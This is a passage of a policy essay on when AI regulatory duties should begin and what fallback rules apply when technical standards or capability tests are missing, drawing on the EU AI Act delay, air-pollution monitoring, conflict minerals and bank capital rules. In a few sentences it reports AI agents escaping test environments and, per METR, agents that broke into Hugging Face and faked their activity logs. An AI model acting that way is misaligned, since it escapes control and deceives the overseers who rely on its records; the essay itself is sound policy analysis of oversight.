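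The condition would itself have required a difficult judgement, because the draft did not define "adequate". The supporting measures could be harmonised standards, substitute specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission could have written the guidelines, judged them adequate and begun the countdown to the duties. A company following the standards committee's work would not have known when its duties would begin until the Commission decided, and might then have had only six months to prepare.

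Governments soon turned against the idea. A February 2026 draft by the Council's presidency removes the conditional mechanism and turns the latest dates into fixed ones, as does the final text. Recital 40 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 accepts the Commission's account of the delays but asks it to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. The recital does not argue directly against the condition, but the likely objection is that a company can plan for a fixed date more easily than for one that depends on a decision in Brussels.

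The change shifts the risk of another delay to companies. Under the proposal, a late standard could have postponed the duties, though only up to the latest date allowed, whereas under the adopted law they start whether or not the standards exist. The Commission's own commitment appears in a recital, which explains a law but creates no enforceable duty.

In practice, the two versions might well have led to the same start date. The Commission would have had to adopt its decision before 2 June for the rules on stand-alone systems to start before 2 December 2027. The logging standard is not due until 30 May, and the Commission's review comes after that. If "adequate" had meant a full set of cited standards, the latest date would have applied anyway. Parliament and the Council mainly gave up the possibility that the Commission would start the rules earlier based on its own guidelines.

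### Who gained from the postponement

The European Parliament adopted the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun. By then, companies preparing for the August deadline had already paid for most of the work, while competitors that had bet on a delay had saved the money. If companies expect another delay in 2027, more of them will wait to prepare.

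Banks welcomed the delay, Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. But the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Her main complaint is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, which the delay does not change.

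Some of the gains will outlast the delay. A system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 clarifies that this exemption covers every further unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 may therefore go on selling the unchanged tool for years without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launches two days later must meet them all. By moving the date, the EU extended this advantage to systems launched in the 16 months after August 2026. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

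Most of the burden falls on the people these systems assess. If biased software rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the AI Act's requirements for testing and human oversight.

### Four ways to set the date

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the Omnibus, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This claim is hard to accept for the starting date, since Parliament and the Council chose a different option within months. There are at least four options for the date, and a simple example shows how they differ.

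Suppose a legislature passes a law on software that screens job applicants. The legislature expects a technical standard for measuring accuracy and bias to arrive on 1 January 2030. Companies need a year to apply the standard, so it wants the duties to begin on 1 January 2031. The standard arrives a year late, on the day the duties were supposed to begin.

| Design | When the duties start | Time to apply the standard | Who bears the cost of the delay | Who gains |
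|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 January 2031 | None | Companies, above all small ones, and the regulator | Applicants, if the regulator can enforce the rules; consultants |
| Conditional start, a year after the standard | 1 January 2032 | 12 months | Applicants, who wait another year | Companies, above all those that have done nothing |
| Conditional start, but no later than 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2031 | 6 months | Applicants and companies, about half each | Companies, for six months |
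| Phased duties | Records and notices on 1 January 2031, accuracy and bias on 1 July 2031 | 6 months | As above, but applicants get some protection on time | The regulator, which has records to work with |

On paper, a fixed date protects applicants on time. But each company has to invent its own test for the first year, and a regulator that brings a case has to argue about the test as well as the software. A large company can hire statisticians and lawyers to defend its method, but a firm with ten employees can hardly afford to. Pressure on the legislature to postpone the date also rises as it approaches, and if the legislature gives in, as the EU did, applicants have to wait longer for protection.

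Delaying a duty until the measurement standard is finished protects companies from a requirement they cannot measure, but it gives them less reason to want the standard finished. Standards committees rely on experts from industry, where much of the expertise is. A company with employees on the committee would gain from every month of disagreement, even if nobody set out to cause delay. If the standard were three years late, applicants would wait three more years, and if the committee gave up, the duties would never begin.

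A latest date limits the loss on both sides. It also gives companies less reason to stall, since delay beyond a certain point only reduces their own time to prepare. How long the extension should be depends on how long an unfinished measurement is worth waiting for, which is partly a political choice. In the example, six months is too short for companies that need a year, and a legislature more concerned about those companies could choose nine months.

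Phasing lets duties that don't depend on an unsettled measurement start first. A company can keep a log, tell applicants that software is involved and record complaints before there is an agreed test of bias. Once there is a standard, the regulator can use those records to check whether it fits the systems in use. The AI Act is also phased, but mostly by type of system and risk. Its first prohibitions applied in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models that August. The logging requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, at the same time as the accuracy requirements, although a company could start keeping basic logs much sooner.

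### Audits that wait for auditors

A duty can also depend on a profession that has yet to develop, rather than on a document that has yet to be written. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors, but only after several years, so that an audit industry could grow first. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. A similar clause had met strong opposition in New York, so a shortage of auditors was probably not the only reason for removing it.

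Illinois enacted the idea in a law that makes yearly audits compulsory in 2028. The governor signed it in July 2026, so auditors have a minimum of nearly 18 months to prepare.

A fixed date makes more sense for audits than for a technical standard, because few people will train as auditors of frontier models until someone has to hire them. If Illinois had made the audit duty conditional on a mature audit profession, it might have waited indefinitely. But a fixed date will draw people into the profession only if they believe the legislature will keep to it. California's deleted clause shows how easily legislators can drop a distant duty that nobody yet relies on.

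The market may also be too small to produce independent auditors. Only a few companies are big enough to count as large developers. An audit firm that specialised in this work and had four clients would get about a quarter of its income from each, which would give it a strong financial reason not to displease any of them. The Illinois ban on auditors having a financial interest in the developer does not remove this dependence, because the audit fee itself creates it. More time would help only if other states adopted similar duties or auditors found other clients.

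### How the US measured fine particles first

The United States successfully put measurement before duty when it regulated air pollution. In July 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first national limits on fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they measure 2.5 micrometres or less across. One limit was an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. A state with an area above the limit would have to write a plan to clean it up, which would affect its factories, power stations and roads.

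The EPA had a definition and an instrument. Its rules described a reference method in which a pump draws 24 cubic metres of air through a filter over 24 hours, at 16.67 litres a minute, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after. At the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the filter would gain only 360 micrograms, about a third of a milligram, so the weighing had to be very precise. But the country had too few of these instruments. Most existing monitors collected all particles up to 10 micrometres, so nobody could say reliably which areas exceeded the new limit.

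Congress dealt with this in a transport law of June 1998, the Transportation Equity Act for the 21st Century. It required the EPA to pay for a national monitoring network and the states to have it running by the end of 1999. After three years of data, each governor had a year to propose which areas met the limits, and the EPA had another year to decide, with a final deadline at the end of 2005. Much like the Commission's rejected proposal, the law made the start conditional and set a latest date, but it also specified what evidence would meet the condition and provided for the money to collect it.

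The three years were necessary because the EPA had defined the limit as a three-year average. If an area recorded annual averages of 17, 14 and 15 micrograms, its three-year average would be 15.3, just above the limit. An official who looked only at the second year would have put the area in the wrong class.

Congress later brought the deadline forward by a year, and the EPA announced its classifications in December 2004, almost seven and a half years after it had set the limits. Measurement was only one cause of the wait. Industry groups also challenged the standards in court, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the main questions until 2001. The EPA had estimated in 1997 that the new standards would eventually prevent about 15,000 early deaths a year. Some people probably died because the work began later, but multiplying that figure by the years of waiting would overstate the number,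 since cleaning up the air would have taken years in any case.

This precedent supports funding measurement and setting a deadline for it, but gives much less support to a three-year wait for AI. A filter that worked in 1999 still worked in 2002, and the particles did not adapt to it. By contrast, the UK's hardest cyber range became too easy in its first round of testing, and results collected over three years would mostly describe models that companies had already replaced. An AI regulator could copy the funding, the precise condition and the deadline, but would need to collect its evidence in months.

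### Whether to wait for evidence

When the EPA set its limits on fine particles, it already had health studies linking them to early death. In AI, people disagree about whether there is enough evidence to regulate at all. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence should guide policy, but argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop people from gathering it.

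They argue first that AI companies control access to their models and records, and can choose what to study and publish. Some harms are also easier to document than others. A chatbot's factual errors are easy to count, but a gradual loss of trust in public information is hard to measure, and there are no statistics on a kind of accident that has never happened. A legislature that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to overlook harms that are hard to measure or that companies don't want to examine. Without a duty to disclose, that evidence may never arrive, and the legislature could wait indefinitely.

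They point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which for years called for more research as a way to put off regulation. The comparison is a warning about motives and does not show that AI's dangers are as well established as those of smoking. Many scientists ask for better evidence in good faith.

Casper and colleagues conclude that the first AI rules should be designed to produce evidence. They list 15 such goals, including registering models, documenting them, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These rules would give regulators the facts to decide whether stricter rules are justified and which measurements those rules could use. Most would not forbid a company to build or sell anything.

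Events in 2026 support part of this. Hugging Face was the first to announce the break-in there, and outside researchers published the activity on RubyGems. A regulator that relied on what companies volunteered would have known less about how often agents escape from tests.

The opposing argument is that early rules fix bad measures in place. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and change is expensive. People usually use his dilemma to argue for acting early, but it also applies to regulation. A measure is easiest to change before companies have built their procedures around it, which is also when legislators know least about whether it works.

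The threshold of 10²⁶ operations shows how a measure can persist. California and New York copied it from President Biden's order after President Trump had revoked that order. By then it was the obvious number to use, although the link between compute and capability was weakening. Europe's accelerated standards carry a similar risk. A provider that follows a cited first version is presumed to comply, even if the committee already has a list of faults to correct in the second. Providers that have paid to implement the first version will also have a reason to resist the correction.

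This objection also applies to information duties, because someone has to define the information. California's duty to report incidents is the kind of rule that Casper and colleagues want, but none of the known breakouts of 2026 had clearly met its definition by the end of November. California's first inventory of high-risk software, which was also meant to produce evidence, was empty. A legislator who saw only these results might conclude that there was little to regulate. Bad evidence can be worse than an acknowledged gap, because people who know they lack data will keep looking for it.

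The risk is smaller when the rule requires facts that a company can establish without settling the harder question. A company can report "every case in which an agent reached a computer outside its test environment" using a log and a description of the environment, but it would need a theory of how catastrophes happen to report "deception that materially increases catastrophic risk." The first rule would cover some trivial cases, and a regulator could narrow it after a year of reading them.

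The two sides are also thinking of different mistakes. If a legislature requires the wrong information, companies waste staff time and the regulator learns less than it hoped. If a technical requirement relies on a measure that doesn't work, it can keep a safe product off the market or allow a dangerous one to be certified. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for technical requirements than for information duties. But legislators should not count on correcting a mistake quickly. The EU took more than eight months to turn the Commission's Omnibus proposal into law, and the main change to the high-risk rules was to their dates.

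## What a rule can do when no measurement is available

The EU's legislators foresaw that some of the AI Act's technical standards might arrive late or never, so they wrote in fallback provisions, which set out what applies if the intended measurement or standard is unavailable. Postponing a duty leaves the question open, whereas a fallback provides an answer now, though usually a less accurate one than the missing measurement would have given. A fallback also determines who loses when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Without evidence either way, the model stays off the market if its developer must prove that it is safe, but can be sold if the government must prove that it is dangerous.

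### A substitute text

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write missing technical rules itself, as "common specifications", under fairly narrow conditions. It does so through an implementing act, a detailed regulation on which a committee of the member states votes. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards organisations must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard on the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period".

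A provider that follows the Commission's specifications gets the same presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard gives. If it uses another method, it has to justify that method as at least equivalent. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, the Commission must repeal the parts of its specifications that cover the same requirements.

The logging standard for high-risk systems shows how much judgement it takes to apply the conditions. CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline, so the first condition seems to be met. But they expect to publish the standard in May 2027, and the Official Journal might cite it around September. The Commission would have to decide whether nine months is a reasonable period. So far it has been reluctant to use the power, and the EU moved the start date instead. A recital of the Act, reproduced by springlex (2024), calls common specifications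 an "exceptional fall back solution". MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers during the delays that the Commission was not considering them.

Common specifications can replace a standard that a committee is slow to write, but writing them still requires knowing how to make the measurement. If engineers disagree about how to test the robustness of recruitment software, the officials who write the specifications will face the same disagreement, probably with fewer engineers to consult. Article 41 also allows common specifications for general-purpose models, where the measurement problem is hardest, but only after the Commission has requested a standard for them, and it had not done so by October 2026.

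General-purpose models have a separate fallback. Under *Article 56*, the Code of Practice had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If it could not be finished by 2 August, when the duties began, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose "common rules" by implementing act. The Code appeared in July 2025, after the May deadline but before the duties began. The Commission approved it, but it remains voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* traces this duty to Article 53.

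The prospect of binding rules may have encouraged companies to help finish the Code, though nobody can show that it did. If the Code had failed, the Commission would have needed to define in a few weeks what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation, which the Code's drafters left vague after months of work.

### Treating doubt as a positive result

A rule can also specify which class applies when a test is inconclusive. The AI Act's compute presumption similarly sets a default class before any test takes place. Two developers have set defaults for inconclusive test results.

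In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety standards (ASL-3). This level was designed for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for earlier models but could not show whether Opus 4 could do it, so the company tightened the security of the model's weights and added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

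Neither company has turned this into a fixed rule for every doubtful case. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports, in which it argues from all the available evidence how large the remaining risk is. An inconclusive test is one piece of evidence in that argument and is less likely than before to decide the model's class by itself. OpenAI's framework permits either choice when the evidence is unclear. That same month, the company was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex in two areas and took the cautious option for cybersecurity but not for long-range autonomy.

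A legislature could set the default for cases where a test is inconclusive. Suppose a test gives an inconclusive result for 40 models, six of which are dangerous. A strict default would put safeguards on all 40, including the 34 harmless ones, while a lenient default would release them all without safeguards. The strict default is better if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does more than about six times as much harm as restricting a harmless one (34 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.7).

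The default also affects how hard developers try to get a clear answer. Twenty failed attempts cost less than 300 and leave more doubt, so a developer has a reason to stop at 20 if doubt counts in its favour. It has a reason to pay for the other 280 only if doubt counts against it.

A strict default stops being useful when no test can clear any strong model, because every new model then falls into the strict class whether or not it needs the safeguards. Regulators should at least know that they would then be relying on a blanket rule. Question sets in biology are close to this point, since the best models already outscore most experts on some of them.

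### A margin of safety

When a test gives a number with a known error, a rule can require action at a level below the dangerous one. How far below depends on the size of the error and on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily or acting too late.

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model whose true score on a hacking test exceeds 50 out of 100. The developer measures a score *x* with a standard error of 5. That is roughly the random error of a test with 100 independent tasks, each worth one point. Assume that the errors follow the normal bell curve and that, before the test, no true score was more likely than another. The true score then has a bell curve centred on *x*, and the chance that it exceeds 50 is

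p = 1 − Φ((50 − x) ÷ 5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Now let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed danger 19. If the regulator requires safeguards, it makes a mistake only when the model is harmless, so the average cost is (1 − p) × 1. If it does not, the average cost is p × 19. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

19p > 1 − p, or p > 1/20

The regulator should therefore act once the chance of exceeding the line passes 5 per cent. A bell curve has 5 per cent of its area more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre. The score at which to act is

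x = 50 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 41.8

The same steps show that if a missed danger is R times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act when p exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R).

| Cost of a missed danger, if a false alarm costs 1 | Act when the chance of exceeding 50 passes | Score, standard error 5 | Score, standard error 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 45.8 | 47.9 |
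| 9 | 10% | 43.6 | 46.8 |
| 19 | 5% | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 99 | 1% | 38.4 | 44.2 |

Raising the weight given to a missed danger from 19 to 99 lowers the score by only about three and a half points, so legislators who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still agree on a margin. At very high ratios, though, the score depends on the far end of the bell curve, where large errors are often more common than the formula assumes.

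If errors in either direction are equally harmful, a threshold needs no safety margin. The European Commission says to compare the estimate of training compute directly with the 10²⁵ threshold, despite an allowed error of 30 per cent, which fits that case. This may be reasonable for compute, since a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. The Code of Practice requires a safety margin for risk tiers but lets the provider choose its size.

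A margin gives developers a reason to measure better. With 100 tasks, a model that scores 44 needs safeguards. If the developer runs 400 tasks, the standard error halves to 2.5 and the line rises to 45.9, so a model with the same score no longer needs them.

The standard error covers only random error. Suppose poor elicitation lowers every score by 10 points. A model that scores 42 then has a corrected score of 52, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold is about 66 per cent instead of 5. Adding more tasks of the same kind would shrink the standard error but leave the 10-point error in place. A regulator that wants a margin for poor elicitation has to guess its size, and a guess of 10 points would change the result more than raising the weight given to a missed danger from 1 to 19.

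### An "undeterminable" category that expires

A law can also let companies report that they don't know, for a limited time. The United States tried this with a rule on minerals from central Africa, which Congress ordered in 2010 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of listed companies, adopted in 2012. A company whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must ask whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where armed groups were making money from mines. Supply chains ran through many traders and smelters, so few manufacturers could trace their metal back to a mine.

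The SEC therefore created a temporary category, "DRC conflict undeterminable". A company could use it if it had investigated and still could not tell whether its minerals had financed armed groups. The company had to describe its investigation and how it would improve it, but did not need an independent audit for those products. Large companies could use the category for two years and small ones for four. After that, companies would have to classify products of unknown origin as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", and the audit would become compulsory.

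The expiry did not work as planned, because in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to describe their own products in this way violated their freedom of speech. The SEC then told companies that they did not have to use any of the labels and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. When the two years ran out, a company that could not trace its minerals no longer faced a harsher label or an audit.

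Legislators could still learn from the reports how far the duty exceeded what companies could do. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 67 per cent of the companies that filed in the first year could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and it found none that could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups. The share that could establish the origin rose from about 30 per cent to about half in the second year and then levelled off. California's first inventory of high-risk software was empty, so it gave legislators no similar evidence.

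An AI law could use the "undeterminable" category for capabilities such as long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI said it had no definitive test. The developer would report "undeterminable", publish what it had tried and name the study that might resolve the question. After a year, a model still in the category would move to the stricter class. A two-year grace period like the SEC's would be too long, because developers replace their leading models within months. The grace period would also have to apply to the capability rather than to each model, or a developer could begin a new grace period with every new model.

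Such a category suits companies because honestly answering "we don't know" costs less than investigating. Its value depends almost entirely on what happens at the end, which is what opponents will attack in court or the legislature. A stricter duty to install safeguards would probably survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a compulsory label.

### A cruder and costlier formula

Bank regulators have more experience than most regulators with risks that nobody can measure well. A bank has to fund part of its business with capital, money from its owners that absorbs losses. Large banks may use their own risk models to calculate part of the capital they need, under standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators.

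The Committee's 2019 rules for trading risk require a bank to provide evidence before it may use its model for a particular risk, such as a change in the price of a seldom-traded bond. One way to qualify is to have at least 100 real prices from the past year. If the bank has too few prices, it must calculate its loss in a period of severe stress, using assumptions at least as cautious as the model's, and hold capital against that loss. If the supervisor rejects the bank's stress scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. A bank can avoid this capital requirement by finding more prices.

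In December 2017 the Committee replaced banks' internal models for operational risk, which includes fraud, computer failures and plain mistakes, with a formula that depends mainly on the size of the business. Banks had used the models to estimate the total loss that they would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Nobody has a thousand years of records, and the banks' methods differed so much that regulators could not compare the results. Under the formula, the capital charge is 12 per cent of the first €1 billion of a measure based on income and costs, 15 per cent of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 per cent of the rest. A bank at €2 billion would need €120 million + €150 million = €270 million in capital, before an adjustment for its past losses. The EU chose not to apply the adjustment, so two banks of the same size need the same capital for operational risk even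 if one loses ten times as much to fraud.

The Commission's guidelines already apply a small version of this approach to AI, by setting a fallback limit for companies that modify a model without knowing how much compute was used to train it. A broader version might base the required security on a capability score where a valid test exists, and on training compute where none does. The compute formula would be strict enough that most developers would prefer to produce a valid test.

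Bank capital absorbs losses whatever caused them, so even a crude capital requirement gives some protection when the regulator has misjudged the risk. AI safeguards are more specific, which limits the comparison with banks. Better security around a model's weights does little to stop the model from deceiving its developer, and a filter for questions about biological viruses does nothing against a cyberattack. A formula could therefore make a developer spend a great deal on the wrong protection.

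### Duties that need no measurement in advance

A law can require a developer to pay for harm, admit inspectors or keep records whatever its model can do, so nobody has to establish a capability level first. Each of these duties still requires someone to prove something.

Liability rules avoid the need to predict harm, which capability tests do badly, because a court looks at what happened. Anthropic proposed this approach, "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", in a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. Under the proposal, the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes but would not decide what precautions they should take while best practice was still developing. However, the victim normally has to prove the harm, the cause and often the developer's fault, with far less access to the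 evidence than the developer has.

Lawmakers can move part of that burden. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after the July break-in.

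Deterrence also weakens as the harm grows. A developer with $2 billion in assets whose model causes $20 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. If investigators trace only half of such cases to a developer, the expected payment is at most a twentieth of the damage. Compulsory insurance would make more money available, but to price the policy, an insurer would want the risk estimate that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

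A rule can require a company to give inspectors access, leaving them to find any problems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would station examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon places staff in weapons factories to watch production as it happens. The proposal also contains a strong objection to relying on access alone. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick", and that without agreed standards regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them and courts are less certain about liability. It would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish a scale of hazard levels within six months.

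Without a hazard scale, an examiner cannot rule that a model is too dangerous to release, but can still establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether an agent left its sandbox and whether anyone switched off a monitor. The six-month deadline for the scale looks optimistic, given how long Europe's standards have taken.

If a rule requires a company to keep logs, the company has to explain any gap in them. The law can go further and presume the worst about any period with missing logs. This is useful for AI incidents, where the developer usually holds the only detailed account. According to METR, the agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, so the records would have to be kept where the agents couldn't alter them to be of much use.

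### Burden of proof in the American proposals

Who must prove what has become a central question in Washington. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying a process under which future models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June was voluntary, according to CSIS. Several proposals for a binding law followed, but none had passed by early December.

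Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Independent organisations would do the verification. Because developers would need approval, doubt or the lack of an answer would count against them.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft in December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.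 A claimant would have to link the action to the model and to the harm, but nobody would need to have measured the model's capability beforehand. Hashim and colleagues report that the power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures only after 18 months. That order makes sense if standards take time to write, but during those 18 months the government could halt a model without an agreed standard for judging it.

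Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, puts the burden on the government. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines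 its ‘safety first’ approach*. A successful petition could halt a model for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

Suppose all the available evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that a new model could help cause a catastrophe.

| Proposal | Who must show what | Probable result at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
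| SAFE AI Act draft, standards | The developer must meet the government's safety standards | Depends on the standard |
| SAFE AI Act draft, liability | A claimant must show that an unintended action caused harm | Release is possible, and the developer pays if harm follows |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |

A standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. By the formula for the safety margin, a court that acts only when danger is more likely than not treats the two as equally bad. A regulator that withholds approval until the chance of danger is below 5 per cent treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad. People who support one of these bills are therefore taking a position on this ratio, whether or not they have thought about it.

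The word "imminent" may matter even more than the probability. The UK's cyber range showed that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network, but no capability test could show that anybody was about to use the model for an attack causing $1 billion in damage. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that its sponsor has since revised, defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, with the same figures for deaths and damage (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). A test result could support a claim that a risk is material.

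A good reason to make the government prove its claim is that an official who can block a product on suspicion can also punish a company for other reasons, and a court is a check on that. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to cut off everyone but US citizens from two Anthropic models. Hashim thinks the draft reflects the worries of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

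The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, would also put the burden on regulators. He wants governments to leave existing rules alone until they understand the "marginal risks" of AI compared with older computer systems. At present that standard would rule out most regulation of catastrophic risk, since even the largest laboratory trial was too small to measure how much a model helps a novice. It also gives the companies with the best evidence little reason to share it. Requiring approval before release would give them a reason, but it cannot produce a valid test where none exists. A licensing office under pressure to decide without a reliable measure may approve models on thin evidence, and the public could take its approval as proof of safety.

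### Over-restriction, permanence and incentives

A cautious fallback will catch many harmless models. If the line is set at 41.8 to leave a safety margin, a model whose true score is 45 will measure above it in about 74 per cent of tests, though that score is five points below the danger threshold. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is a filter that inconveniences a few biologists, but much less so if it is a ban.

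The regulator should match its response to the chance that a model exceeds the line. Suppose a ban on release does ten times as much harm as a filter, so that a missed danger does only 1.9 times as much harm as a mistaken ban. The regulator should then ban the model only when the chance of exceeding the line passes 34 per cent (1 ÷ 2.9), which happens at a score of about 48. Between 42 and 48, it would require only the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025, when they added extra protection to the models they were unsure about and released them.

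Temporary rules also tend to stay. If no harmonised standard arrives, the Commission has no duty to repeal its common specifications, and companies that have paid to follow them would have little reason to want them replaced. An expiry date helps only if the law also specifies what replaces the rule. The conflict-minerals rule included a stricter requirement to follow its temporary one, but after the 2014 ruling the stricter requirement never took effect.

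A stopgap rule lasts longest when only the legislature can change it. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and it would override the state laws that might otherwise fill the gap. If someone developed a better test, only Congress could update the rule.

The effect on research into better measures depends on who bears the burden of the fallback and whether that party can reduce it by measuring. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described "penalty defaults", contract rules designed to be unattractive to the better-informed side so that it reveals what it knows. The Basel rule for seldom-traded bonds works in much the same way, because a bank that collects enough prices gets a lower charge. The operational-risk formula doesn't reward better measurement, so a European bank that invented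 an excellent model of fraud would still need the same capital.

A developer that can escape the fallback by passing a test will look for the test its model is most likely to pass. The regulator would therefore have to approve the test before the developer sees the result and check it for weak elicitation and leaked questions. Good tests also help competitors who did not pay for them, so each developer may prefer to accept the fallback for a while and hope that somebody else develops the test. A legislature could charge a fee to every developer that relies on the fallback and spend the money on developing the missing test. The fee would stop when the test was ready, so developers would have some reason to want it finished.
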